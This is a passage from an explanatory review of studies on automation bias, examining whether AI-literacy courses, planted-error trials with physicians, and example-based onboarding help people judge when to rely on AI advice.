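Parasuraman and Manzey's account helps explain why knowing that a tool can be wrong isn't enough. They give attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. They also find that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. On this view, a reviewer can know that she should check the tool's output and still not do it when she is busy, and reducing her other work may help as much as another warning.

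### Does it help to know how the tool works?

Many courses go beyond a warning and teach how AI systems produce their outputs, which is closer to what the AI Act calls AI literacy. Researchers have begun to study such teaching in people without technical training, for example in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). The hope is that someone who understands how a model learns from data will also know when to doubt it.

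*Misplaced Trust* (2020) gives some reason for caution. In this experiment, people with five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning made decisions with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They followed incorrect recommendations even when they could usually do the task correctly on their own, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. They therefore had both knowledge about the tool and, in effect, a cue about the specific case.

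The experiment compared people who already differed in expertise, so it doesn't measure what a course would add. People at every level followed some wrong recommendations, but experts didn't necessarily follow as many as beginners. The experiment does show that people can understand the system's output and still not act on that understanding.

*Misplaced Trust* also suggests giving users a small amount of well-chosen information about the system, because more information does not necessarily protect against over-reliance. It further suggests that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning for interpreting a system's results. Many educators who teach machine learning to non-technical audiences deliberately avoid mathematics. A caseworker may have taken the wrong course if she has learned what a neural network is but is unsure what a probability of 0.3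 implies for the claim she is reviewing.

A warning that a tool can be wrong also leaves out how often the reviewer is wrong herself, which she needs to know. Suppose the tool errs in 10 of every 100 cases and she errs in 20. If the warning leads her to override the tool whenever she disagrees with it, she ends up with 20 errors instead of the 10 she would have had by following it. If she errs in only five, overriding it halves the number of errors.

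In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022, *Adapting to the algorithm*) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback from which they could judge their own skill. They found that comparing the two directly encouraged people to use the algorithm selectively. This comparison is more promising than a general warning because it gives people a reason to accept the tool's help as well as a reason to refuse it. It also takes more work to provide, since an organisation must first find out how accurate its reviewers are without the tool.

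## Do professionals who have taken an AI course still follow wrong advice?

The crews in the flight experiment were students who had heard a few sentences about over-reliance. Doctors who have taken a long course on AI know far more about the tool, and they can weigh its advice against their own professional skill. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 such doctors in Pakistan. They published the trial in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

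All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write good prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. To enter the trial, they needed at least ten hours of instruction that included hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Few hospitals are likely to give their staff this much training before introducing a new tool.

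### The planted errors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers thought trained doctors should be able to spot them. The cases came in random order, so a case's position didn't reveal whether its recommendation contained errors.

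About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

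| | Accurate advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of the six | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are much too large to put down to chance, and they probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affected a physician who read it. The second group received accurate recommendations on three of the six cases. If the averages cover all six cases and this group did as well as the other on those three, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, where the gap would be about 23 points. About 30% of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled them. If the gap came only from those who did consult it, their gap on those cases would be about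 33 points. The 23-point and 33-point figures are rough estimates.

The harm was also uneven. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary around their average, was 30.5 points in the group with wrong advice and 19.7 in the other. Mixing good and bad recommendations would widen the spread somewhat, but if every wrong recommendation had lowered every physician's score by the same 23 points, the standard deviation would have been only about 23. So in some cases physicians apparently noticed the error or never read it, while in others they lost most of the points. With only three planted errors, the average depends a good deal on how convincing those particular errors were.

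The study tested whether trained doctors notice a mistake when one appears. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters less that GPT-4o is an old model than it would in a test of the model itself. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### Why the result does not show that training fails

Both groups in the trial had access to ChatGPT and had taken the course. They differed only in whether some of the advice was wrong, so the 14-point drop measures the effect of wrong advice on trained physicians. In his newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel attributed the drop to "AI exposure" and concluded, "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." But the trial had no group without ChatGPT or without the course, so it can't show what effect either had.

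Qazi and his colleagues did not test untrained physicians, so their results could mean that the course helped, made no difference or did harm. Suppose untrained physicians had scored 85% on the same test with accurate advice. If they had scored 60% with the planted errors, the course would have cut the drop in scores by about half, from 25 points to 12. If they had scored 73% with the errors, the course would have made no difference, and if they had scored 80%, it would have made the drop larger.

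The last possibility is plausible. A course that spends hours on writing better prompts may make doctors more eager to use the tool and more confident in its output, and the part on critical evaluation may not offset this.

The trial's finding still matters to anyone who relies on a course as a safeguard. Even after twenty hours of training that included practice in evaluating AI output, physicians remained vulnerable to errors that their trainers' colleagues had expected doctors to be able to spot.

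To measure the course's effect, a trial would need both trained and untrained physicians, with each group split between accurate and flawed advice. The course would have helped if flawed advice lowered scores less among trained physicians than untrained ones, and the trained physicians scored at least as well with accurate advice. The researchers calculated in their registered plan that 50 physicians would be enough to detect an 8-point effect from flawed advice. Detecting that a course had reduced that effect by 8 points would take about 200, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own chance variation.

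### Would wrong advice from a colleague have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They pointed out that the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. For example, a doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may then make the same diagnosis. If that effect fully explains the result, the physicians were responding to plausible misinformation, and it did not matter that it came from an AI.

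The trial can't rule this out, since all the planted errors were attributed to ChatGPT. It also had no group that worked without advice, so, as in the mammography experiment, part of the gap may reflect help from the accurate recommendations rather than harm from the wrong ones.

Chatbots may be especially persuasive. Sánchez discusses the concern that their fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that the studies in his review did not test this directly. If the concern is right, it might apply equally to a fluent, assured colleague.

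In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatologists answer questions about skin disease on their own, then showed them a language model's answers with the sources it cited and let them revise their own. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). The experiment did not test an AI course.

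Before revising, the physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. How often they held on to a correct answer depended heavily on this judgement:

| Physician's view of the sources behind a wrong answer | Kept her own correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians mostly deferred to the model when they thought the evidence supported its answer, as they might have done with a well-referenced letter from a specialist. People who simply deferred to machines would have done so whether or not the sources looked convincing. However, the comparison is limited because the researchers did not randomize how convincing the sources looked. A physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. The researchers had told the physicians to judge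 the sources separately from the answer, but that is hard to do.

Researchers could test directly whether the source of wrong advice matters by changing only its label. They would give physicians the same wrong recommendations, telling some, chosen at random, that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced colleague had. A third group would get no advice. If physicians did equally badly under both labels, and worse than those without advice, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that the source hardly matters. If they did worse under the AI label, something about AI advice in particular would be adding to the harm.

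The two sources would need to have the same stated accuracy. Otherwise, a doctor who trusted the AI more might only be acting sensibly on her beliefs about its record, as most of Skitka's students did when they chose between the computer and the gauges.

Labels alone would not show whether a physician skipped her own search, as Skitka's students probably did, or searched fully and still found the wrong recommendation more convincing. Only skipping the search is automation bias in the strict sense. Researchers could tell the two apart by recording which reference sources each physician opened and how long she spent on the case before and after reading the advice.

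Course design should depend on which account is correct. If doctors are especially likely to accept wrong advice from machines, lessons about AI address the right problem. If they tend to accept plausible wrong diagnoses from any source, they may gain more from practice in testing each suggested diagnosis against the findings, whether it comes from a chatbot or the doctor on the previous shift. Even then, AI deserves special attention because software can suggest a diagnosis for every patient, whereas a colleague might do so for only a few a week.

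### What trained physicians gain from access

In an earlier trial, the same group studied the benefits of access to a language model. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they randomly assigned 60 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, either with a language model and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in the journal Nature Health, describes the results. The physicians without the model were encouraged to search the web and medical databases, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Doctors*. They only had to avoid language models, including the AI summaries in Google's results.

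All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to recognise its mistakes, according to a statement by Qazi's university, LUMS.

Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the physicians with the model do not seem to have scored higher because they worked longer, or to have simply left the cases to the model.

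This benefit already accounts for any harm from the model's own mistakes, because the researchers did not alter its output. The harm measured in the trial with planted errors can't be subtracted from it, because the researchers in that trial chose how many recommendations would be wrong. How much harm overreliance does at work depends on the tool's error rate as well as on the doctor. If a wrong recommendation lowers performance by 23 points, as estimated above, a tool that is wrong on one case in ten would lower it by about 2.3 points on average, and one that is wrong on half of cases would lower it by 11.5.

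The trial's results also suggest underreliance. The model's answers alone scored 11.5 points higher than those of the physicians who had access to it. On many cases, therefore, these trained doctors either didn't ask for the right answer, didn't get it with the prompts they wrote, or got it and didn't use it.

Following the model every time would not have been ideal either, because physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi said that in these cases the model seemed to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances. A useful course would teach doctors to recognise such cases, which is more specific than teaching them that AI makes mistakes.

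### How much of the gain came from the course?

The published abstract of the 60-physician trial concludes that the results underscore a "critical need for AI education". That may be true, but the trial supports it no better than the planted errors support Patel's opposite view. Physicians in both groups had taken the course, so the 27.5-point difference between them is the effect of having the model. Untrained physicians might have gained less from the model, or just as much.

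In an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of 50 American physicians had access to GPT-4. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. According to MedPath's *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the participants had received no explicit training in writing prompts. These untrained doctors gained 2 points from GPT-4, compared with 27.5 for the trained doctors, so it would appear that training adds about 25 points.

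Some researchers lean towards this inference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for instance, contrasts the older trial with recent work and suggests that benefits may be stronger when doctors also get AI-literacy training.

The scores suggest another explanation. The American and Pakistani physicians had similar scores with a model (76% and 71%) but not without one (74% and 43%). Nearly all of the contrast between the trials therefore comes from the groups that had *no* access to a model, and a course on using language models can hardly explain how doctors perform without them. The Pakistani physicians had more room to improve, used a later version of the model, and worked in a different health system. Training may have helped, but comparing the two trials can't show how much. Sánchez also points out that the proposed explanations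 for the older result, including poor prompting, remain untested.

A much larger study from 2026 has a similar problem. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries before and after a 1.5-hour online course. The course covered uses of AI in diagnosis and treatment, privacy, and ethics, and included instructions to examine the AI's answers and reasoning carefully before accepting them. The physicians' average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

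However, the physicians were allowed to use ChatGPT only in the second test, so the rise of 20.7 points combines the effect of the course with the effect of the chatbot. A physician who skipped the course but used the chatbot might have improved just as much. The researchers used two sets of questions of similar difficulty and swapped them between tests so that nobody saw the same question twice, but this doesn't separate the effect of the course from that of the chatbot.

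Qunaibi and colleagues explain that a control group without the course was impractical, because the course was what attracted people to the study and kept them in it. Even so, fewer than one in five eligible physicians finished. A waiting list might have solved the problem. Half of the physicians could have taken the second test with ChatGPT before the course, and everyone would still have received the course.

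The test also counted only correct answers and didn't record which wrong suggestions the physicians accepted, so even with a control group it would not have shown whether the advice to examine AI answers carefully had any effect. The physicians became more confident in AI's accuracy during the study, which may have been reasonable, since they had just seen their scores go up with its help. But a hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors should check that its course does not raise their confidence faster than their ability to judge the output.

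### Medical students with a lecture and a chatbot

Students just starting to learn diagnosis have less knowledge to help them resist a wrong suggestion. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. The students first heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot, and ranked them again. Afterward, they rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

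Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate, and 94 stayed the same. Average accuracy improved, and the students who had scored lowest at first gained the most. Some of that pattern would appear with any second attempt, because the lowest scorers had the most room to improve and a few of them had probably been unlucky the first time.

About one student in seven did worse after consulting the chatbot, despite a recent lecture on its limitations. As in the Pakistani trials, everyone had the same teaching, so nobody knows how many would have done worse without the lecture. The pilot also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot. Some students change a correct answer when they get the chance to reconsider, so the chatbot may not have caused all 26 declines.

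Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they regard as consistent with automation bias. However, the students rated only how much the AI influenced them, and those who got worse seem to have been right that it did. To find out whether students could tell helpful influence from harmful, the researchers would have had to ask whether the chatbot had made their ranking better or worse, and compare the answers with the scores.

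The researchers recommend combining coursework on AI's limits with case practice, followed by a discussion led by a teacher. The discussion may be the most valuable part, because a student who has moved the correct diagnosis down her list on the chatbot's advice won't know she made a mistake until someone tells her the answer. If no one does, she could finish the exercise trusting the chatbot more than when she began.

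## Does practice on chosen examples teach reviewers when to rely on a tool?

A student who learns the right answer after each case can see when a chatbot misled her, but what she concludes about the chatbot in general depends on which cases she practised on. The radiologists in the mammography experiment practised only on cases where the tool's suggestion was correct, but random cases might not have been much better. If a tool errs on one mammogram in ten, a radiologist who practises on ten random ones will see about one mistake, and she can't learn from one mistake which kinds of image the tool tends to get wrong.

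In example-based onboarding, trainers deliberately choose the cases that reviewers practise on. Suppose a tool often misses tumours in dense breast tissue, which a radiologist reads better on her own, but picks up tiny calcium deposits that she tends to overlook. Her trainers find such groups of cases, describe each group in words, and let her practise on an example from each with feedback. Ideally, she learns a few specific rules, such as "in dense tissue, go by your own reading", instead of a general suspicion of the tool.

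### Early versions

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), trainees tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the reviews came from a travel site, and paid writers had invented the other half. A simple model classified 86% correctly, partly because people who imagine a stay tend to write "Chicago" where real guests name particular places. Trainees first judged ten reviews, and after each one they saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had influenced the model most. They then judged 20 new reviews without help.

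In an online study of 480 people, the trained groups got about 60% right, which was better than the untrained group but far below the model's accuracy. Only two of the five tutorials beat no training by a clear margin, and one of those used ten random examples. Examples that an algorithm chose to cover the most important words did no better than the random ones. In a smaller in-person study, all 12 people who saw examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered.

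These tutorials used patterns the model had found to teach people how to do the task, but did not cover when to trust the model. The model also happened to be right on all ten chosen examples, so the examples could not have taught trainees about its mistakes.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) simulated an AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Trainees worked through nine questions that an algorithm had chosen to represent the topics. After each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting questions that marked the edge of the topic. They then wrote a rule in their own words for when to trust the AI.

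Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians. Trainees with the right rules scored 62.8 on a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, and the rest scored 53.5. The rules may not explain the whole gap, because the successful trainees may have been better readers. Trainees overall scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for an untrained group. That comparison probably understates the effect of training, because untrained participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and trainees could not.

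### How the algorithm finds and describes regions

Half of the trainees had failed to put the lesson into words, so the group's next method stated it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm IntegrAI in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In their main experiment, people could see an image-recognition program's answer while they decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light.

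The method starts with records from before training, when 25 people judged images alone and then with the AI. For each image, the researchers had the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer, and whether someone with access to the AI's answer chose to use it. The best choice is to use the AI when it is right and the person alone is wrong. Otherwise, the algorithm treats ignoring the AI as the best choice, since using it would gain nothing.

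Next, a separate model converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content, and the words that describe them, get similar embeddings, so photographs of highways at night end up close together. The algorithm then searches the space of embeddings for regions. Each region has a centre, a radius, weights for how much each dimension counts when measuring distance, and a recommendation either to use the AI or to ignore it.

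The algorithm scores each candidate region by its gain:

gain = mistakes under people's present habits − mistakes if they followed the recommendation

Suppose a region contains 40 images of highways at night. If people now make 14 mistakes on them and would make 8 by ignoring the AI, the gain is 6. If the AI is unreliable in a region but people already ignore it there, the gain is zero, and the algorithm doesn't include a lesson on that region. This is the main difference from a plain list of the tool's weaknesses.

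A region must also fall within set size limits, and most of its images must share the same best choice. In one of the researchers' tests, a region could hold 1% to 20% of all the images, and at least 80% of the images in it had to share the same best choice. After accepting a region, the algorithm searches for the next one on the assumption that people will follow the new rule in the first. Where regions overlap, the recommendation shared by most of them applies. The algorithm found ten regions for the traffic-light experiment.

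A large language model then writes the descriptions. It receives captions of 15 images from inside the region and five from outside, and drafts a sentence that separates them. To check the draft, the algorithm looks for two counterexamples: the image outside the region that best fits the description, and the image inside that fits it worst. It gives both to the language model, which writes a new version. In the paper's illustration, the first draft describes a highway at night in various kinds of weather. It doesn't mention the lack of cars, because captions describe only what is in a picture. One counterexample is a city street at night with many cars, and after two more rounds the description specifies an uncongested highway.

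Mozannar and colleagues also tested the search on simulated data where they had planted the regions. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match, the match between found and planted regions was 0.02 for the traffic images and 0.17 for a set of exam questions. Rival methods did no better overall. A region that only partly matches the real pattern can still be useful, but trainees may be learning rules that are less precise than they sound.

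### What the trainee sees

The trainee first tries a few images alone and reads a card about the AI. In this experiment, the card gave the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%). It also gave the AI's accuracy by type of image, for example 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four.

The trainee then takes one lesson for each region. She sees an image and the AI's answer, and either answers herself or presses a button to use the AI's answer. She learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. She then sees that the image belongs to a larger group, along with the group's description, the recommendation, the accuracy of people and the AI on that group, and a gallery of more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

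The researchers also tried showing the recommendations during the real task. When a new image fell into a known region, the screen showed that region's description and advice on whether to use the AI.

### Results on two tasks

The second task consisted of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of correct answers.

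| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice with feedback, no region descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

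On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct image in 20. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 50 people per group, its true size could plausibly be from 2 to 9 points. Everyone had read the card with basic facts about the AI, so the gain is what the lessons added beyond the card. Trained people also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

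It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. One group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a rival method, but saw no descriptions of regions. This group's improvement was not statistically significant, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their lessons went beyond familiarity with the task. But the group with full lessons was only 2.2 points ahead, a difference that could easily be chance, so ordinary practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

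When people received recommendations without training, accuracy fell only on the exam questions, from 75.0% to 69.8%, and even this difference could be chance once the number of comparisons is taken into account. On the traffic images, people with recommendations alone scored higher than people without them, though again not by a clear margin. The recommendations slowed people down on both tasks. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that recommendations without training made people perform worse. Mozannar suggested to MIT News that such recommendations confuse people, who also dislike being told what to do. If so, it is odd that accuracy did not visibly fall on the images.

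Trained people pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images when no recommendations were on screen and on 66.5% when they were. The recommendations evidently led people to use the AI's answer more often, but their accuracy did not improve.

### Why the lessons did not help with exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's explanations, which often included a statement that the question had no clear answer. Such a statement is a cue about that specific question, so people without lessons may already have known when to be careful. The researchers also mention the 20-point gap between people and the AI.

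That gap matters because knowing when to ignore the AI is useful only to someone who can do better without it. With traffic lights, there are only two possible answers, so a person who rejects the wrong one gives the right one. A person who rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question still has to choose among the other three, and these participants knew only about half of the answers unaided. A radiologist choosing a BI-RADS category also has several options, but she is much more skilled at her task than these participants were at theirs.

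The quality of the lessons is another possible explanation. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, re-examined the exam-question result. They judged whether a group of cases is worth a lesson by two measures:

- Coverage is the tool's errors in the group divided by all its errors.
- The error ratio is the tool's wrong answers in the group divided by its right answers there.

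If a tool makes 100 errors and a group contains 30 of them along with 60 right answers, the group's coverage is 30% and its error ratio is 0.5, so one answer in three is wrong. GPT-3.5's error ratio was above 0.5 in every mathematics subject that Stringham and colleagues checked, so there were weaknesses to teach. But IntegrAI's descriptions of the weak mathematics subjects scored only 2.4 out of 5 for accuracy, whereas descriptions produced by showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5.

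Stringham and colleagues then repeated the lessons with 20 people and a different test. Before and after the lessons, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen participants got better at predicting its failures. Since everyone had the lessons and saw the same questions twice, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

Participants' accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They improved mostly on subjects that the lessons named, and seem to have applied some rules to questions that the rules didn't fit. A radiologist with a rule about dense breast tissue could make the same mistake, since density is a matter of degree.

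A person can also predict that the tool will fail and still not know the right answer, so better predictions don't guarantee better decisions. An organisation that tested both predictions and decisions would learn whether its reviewers lack knowledge of the tool or the skill to decide without it.

Better tools may have fewer error patterns to teach reviewers. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these contained 38% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one such group, which contained 11% of its errors. Even a reviewer who learned to recognize that group perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%.

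### Teaching people about their own skill

Many people misjudge their own skill, which makes it hard to know when to override a tool. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, designed a tutorial to correct this. Their 249 online participants answered logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. They did six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. About half received the tutorial, which gave them the right answer after each practice question and, if they had answered incorrectly, explained why. The others did the same four questions without feedback.

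On the last six questions, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or to any measure of reliance. He and colleagues suggest that it helped some people and harmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. They divided the trainees by whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score on the first six questions:

| | Overestimated (50 people), before → after | Underestimated (37 people), before → after |
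|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

Trainees in these two groups also estimated their own scores more accurately after the tutorial. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14.

This might help someone who overestimates herself. She keeps her wrong answers because she thinks she knows better than the AI, and seeing her mistakes gives her a reason to listen to it. Someone who underestimates herself learns that she is better than she thought, and she also sees the AI get two of the four practice questions wrong, a higher error rate than in each test, where it got two of six wrong. He et al. suggest that she may then think she is better than the AI and reject advice she should take.

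The figures only partly fit this account. If the underestimators had come to feel superior to the AI, they should have kept their correct answers more often when the AI was wrong, but they kept them much less often. They also switched to the AI's answer about as often as before (47% and 48% of disagreements).

Luck could produce the same pattern, as it may have among the medical students. Some underestimators had probably guessed well the first time and would usually score lower on the next six questions, while overestimators who had guessed badly would tend to score higher. Both groups moved towards the average score across all participants, which was 57%. Luck could even explain the improvement in self-assessment, because these trainees were selected for having misjudged themselves the first time.

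The researchers report how overestimators and underestimators changed with the tutorial but not without it, so they cannot separate the tutorial's effect from luck. The comparison between people with and without the tutorial is therefore the most reliable result, and it shows no clear benefit. Still, He and colleagues sensibly advise that a tutorial should show the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the tool and the trainee. Otherwise a capable reviewer may remember mainly that the tool was wrong.

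### Would it work for professionals?

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who did a single online session for a few dollars, and some may not have engaged with the lessons at all. Stringham et al. piloted their study with six such participants, trusted only two to have understood the task, and recruited doctoral students in language processing and the students' friends instead. He et al. excluded 65 of their 314 recruits for failing attention checks. Inattention would make training look less effective than it could be for a radiologist who will use the tool every day.

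Professionals also have more skill to fall back on when they reject the tool's output, so knowing when to reject it should be more useful to them. But their habits may need different corrections. Raees and Papangelis note that people who lack expertise tend to rely more on AI, especially for complex tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that experts in competitive question answering failed to use helpful AI advice in 3.9% of opportunities, while the AI misled them in 1.7%. Because IntegrAI builds its lessons from people's current habits, lessons based on online participants could teach experts to avoid mistakes they rarely make.

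A hospital would therefore need records of its own radiologists reading with and without the tool, on cases with known answers. Mozannar told MIT News that the amount of available data is the method's biggest limitation. In cancer screening, the most important errors are rare. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool misses one cancer in five, the hospital would need about 42,000 mammograms to collect 50 misses. It could add cancer cases from its archive, but it would have to repeat much of the work whenever an update changed where the tool fails.

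Some professionals already practise on examples. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 experienced readers watched a ten-minute video and reviewed 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer. All of them had this training, so the study can't show whether it improved their judgement of the AI. No published trial appears to have tested lessons built from discovered regions on working professionals, although researchers have designed practice exercises for child-welfare workers.

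The best argument for practice is that real work often lacks feedback. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer each time adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds. In a practice session with old cases, a radiologist can learn within seconds, rather than months later, that she missed a cancer.

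An organisation that has found a region where the tool performs worse than its reviewers could also hide the tool's output there, so that reviewers have no rule to remember or misapply. Lee proposes defining such "regions-of-no-use" as part of onboarding. Training is more useful where the region's boundary depends on something only the reviewer knows, such as a lump she felt during an examination or a detail of the patient's history that the tool never received.

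## Does experiencing a tool's failures teach more than being told of them?

Reviewers can learn that a tool sometimes fails by being told so or by seeing it fail as they use it. Most of the tutorials in the previous section combined the two. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology separated them in experiments on process control, in which people supervise automated equipment and step in when something breaks. They warned every participant that the tool could fail, but only some participants experienced failures in practice.

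### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for ignoring the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. When a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor, a decision-support tool raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

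The tool could therefore fail in two ways. If it raised no alarm for a fault, a student who relied on it would make an omission error. If it named the wrong fault, she might order the wrong repair, a commission error. She could guard against both by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds when she clicked on it. But she had to fit these checks around recording a reading every minute and responding to a symbol that appeared at random.

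All the students first learned to find faults by hand. They then practised with the tool for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the tool might fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the tool handled all ten faults correctly. For the other, it raised no alarm for two of them. The experimenter told the students in this second group which faults they had detected, so that nobody overlooked the failures.

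The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The tool handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and named the wrong fault for the fourteenth. The table shows how many students failed to notice a missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| | Only told that the tool could fail | Told, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
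| First missed alarm in the test | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm in the test | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The students who had experienced failures also looked at the system more often when the tool reported nothing wrong, clicking 19 times a minute compared with 14.

These percentages come from small groups. They imply that eight of ten students in the told-only group missed the first fault, compared with two of eleven in the group that had experienced failures. The analysis included 23 students, so one or two seem to be missing from the told-only count. Even if two more students in that group had noticed the fault, the gap would still be eight of twelve against two of eleven. Everyone had heard the warning, so the gap measures what experiencing failures added to it, and the experiment can't show whether the warning itself helped.

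By the second missed alarm, about 20 minutes later, the students who had only been told about failures had almost caught up. One real failure had apparently taught them what the others had learned in practice. The students with practice missed both faults equally often, which suggests that the second was no easier to notice. The benefit of practice was therefore that the first failure happened in training, where it could do no damage. That matters a great deal if the first failure at work would be an undetected cancer or a loss of cabin pressure.

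### A lesson about one function only

The practice made no apparent difference to how students handled the tool's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the tool named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. However, an experiment with 23 people could miss a moderate difference.

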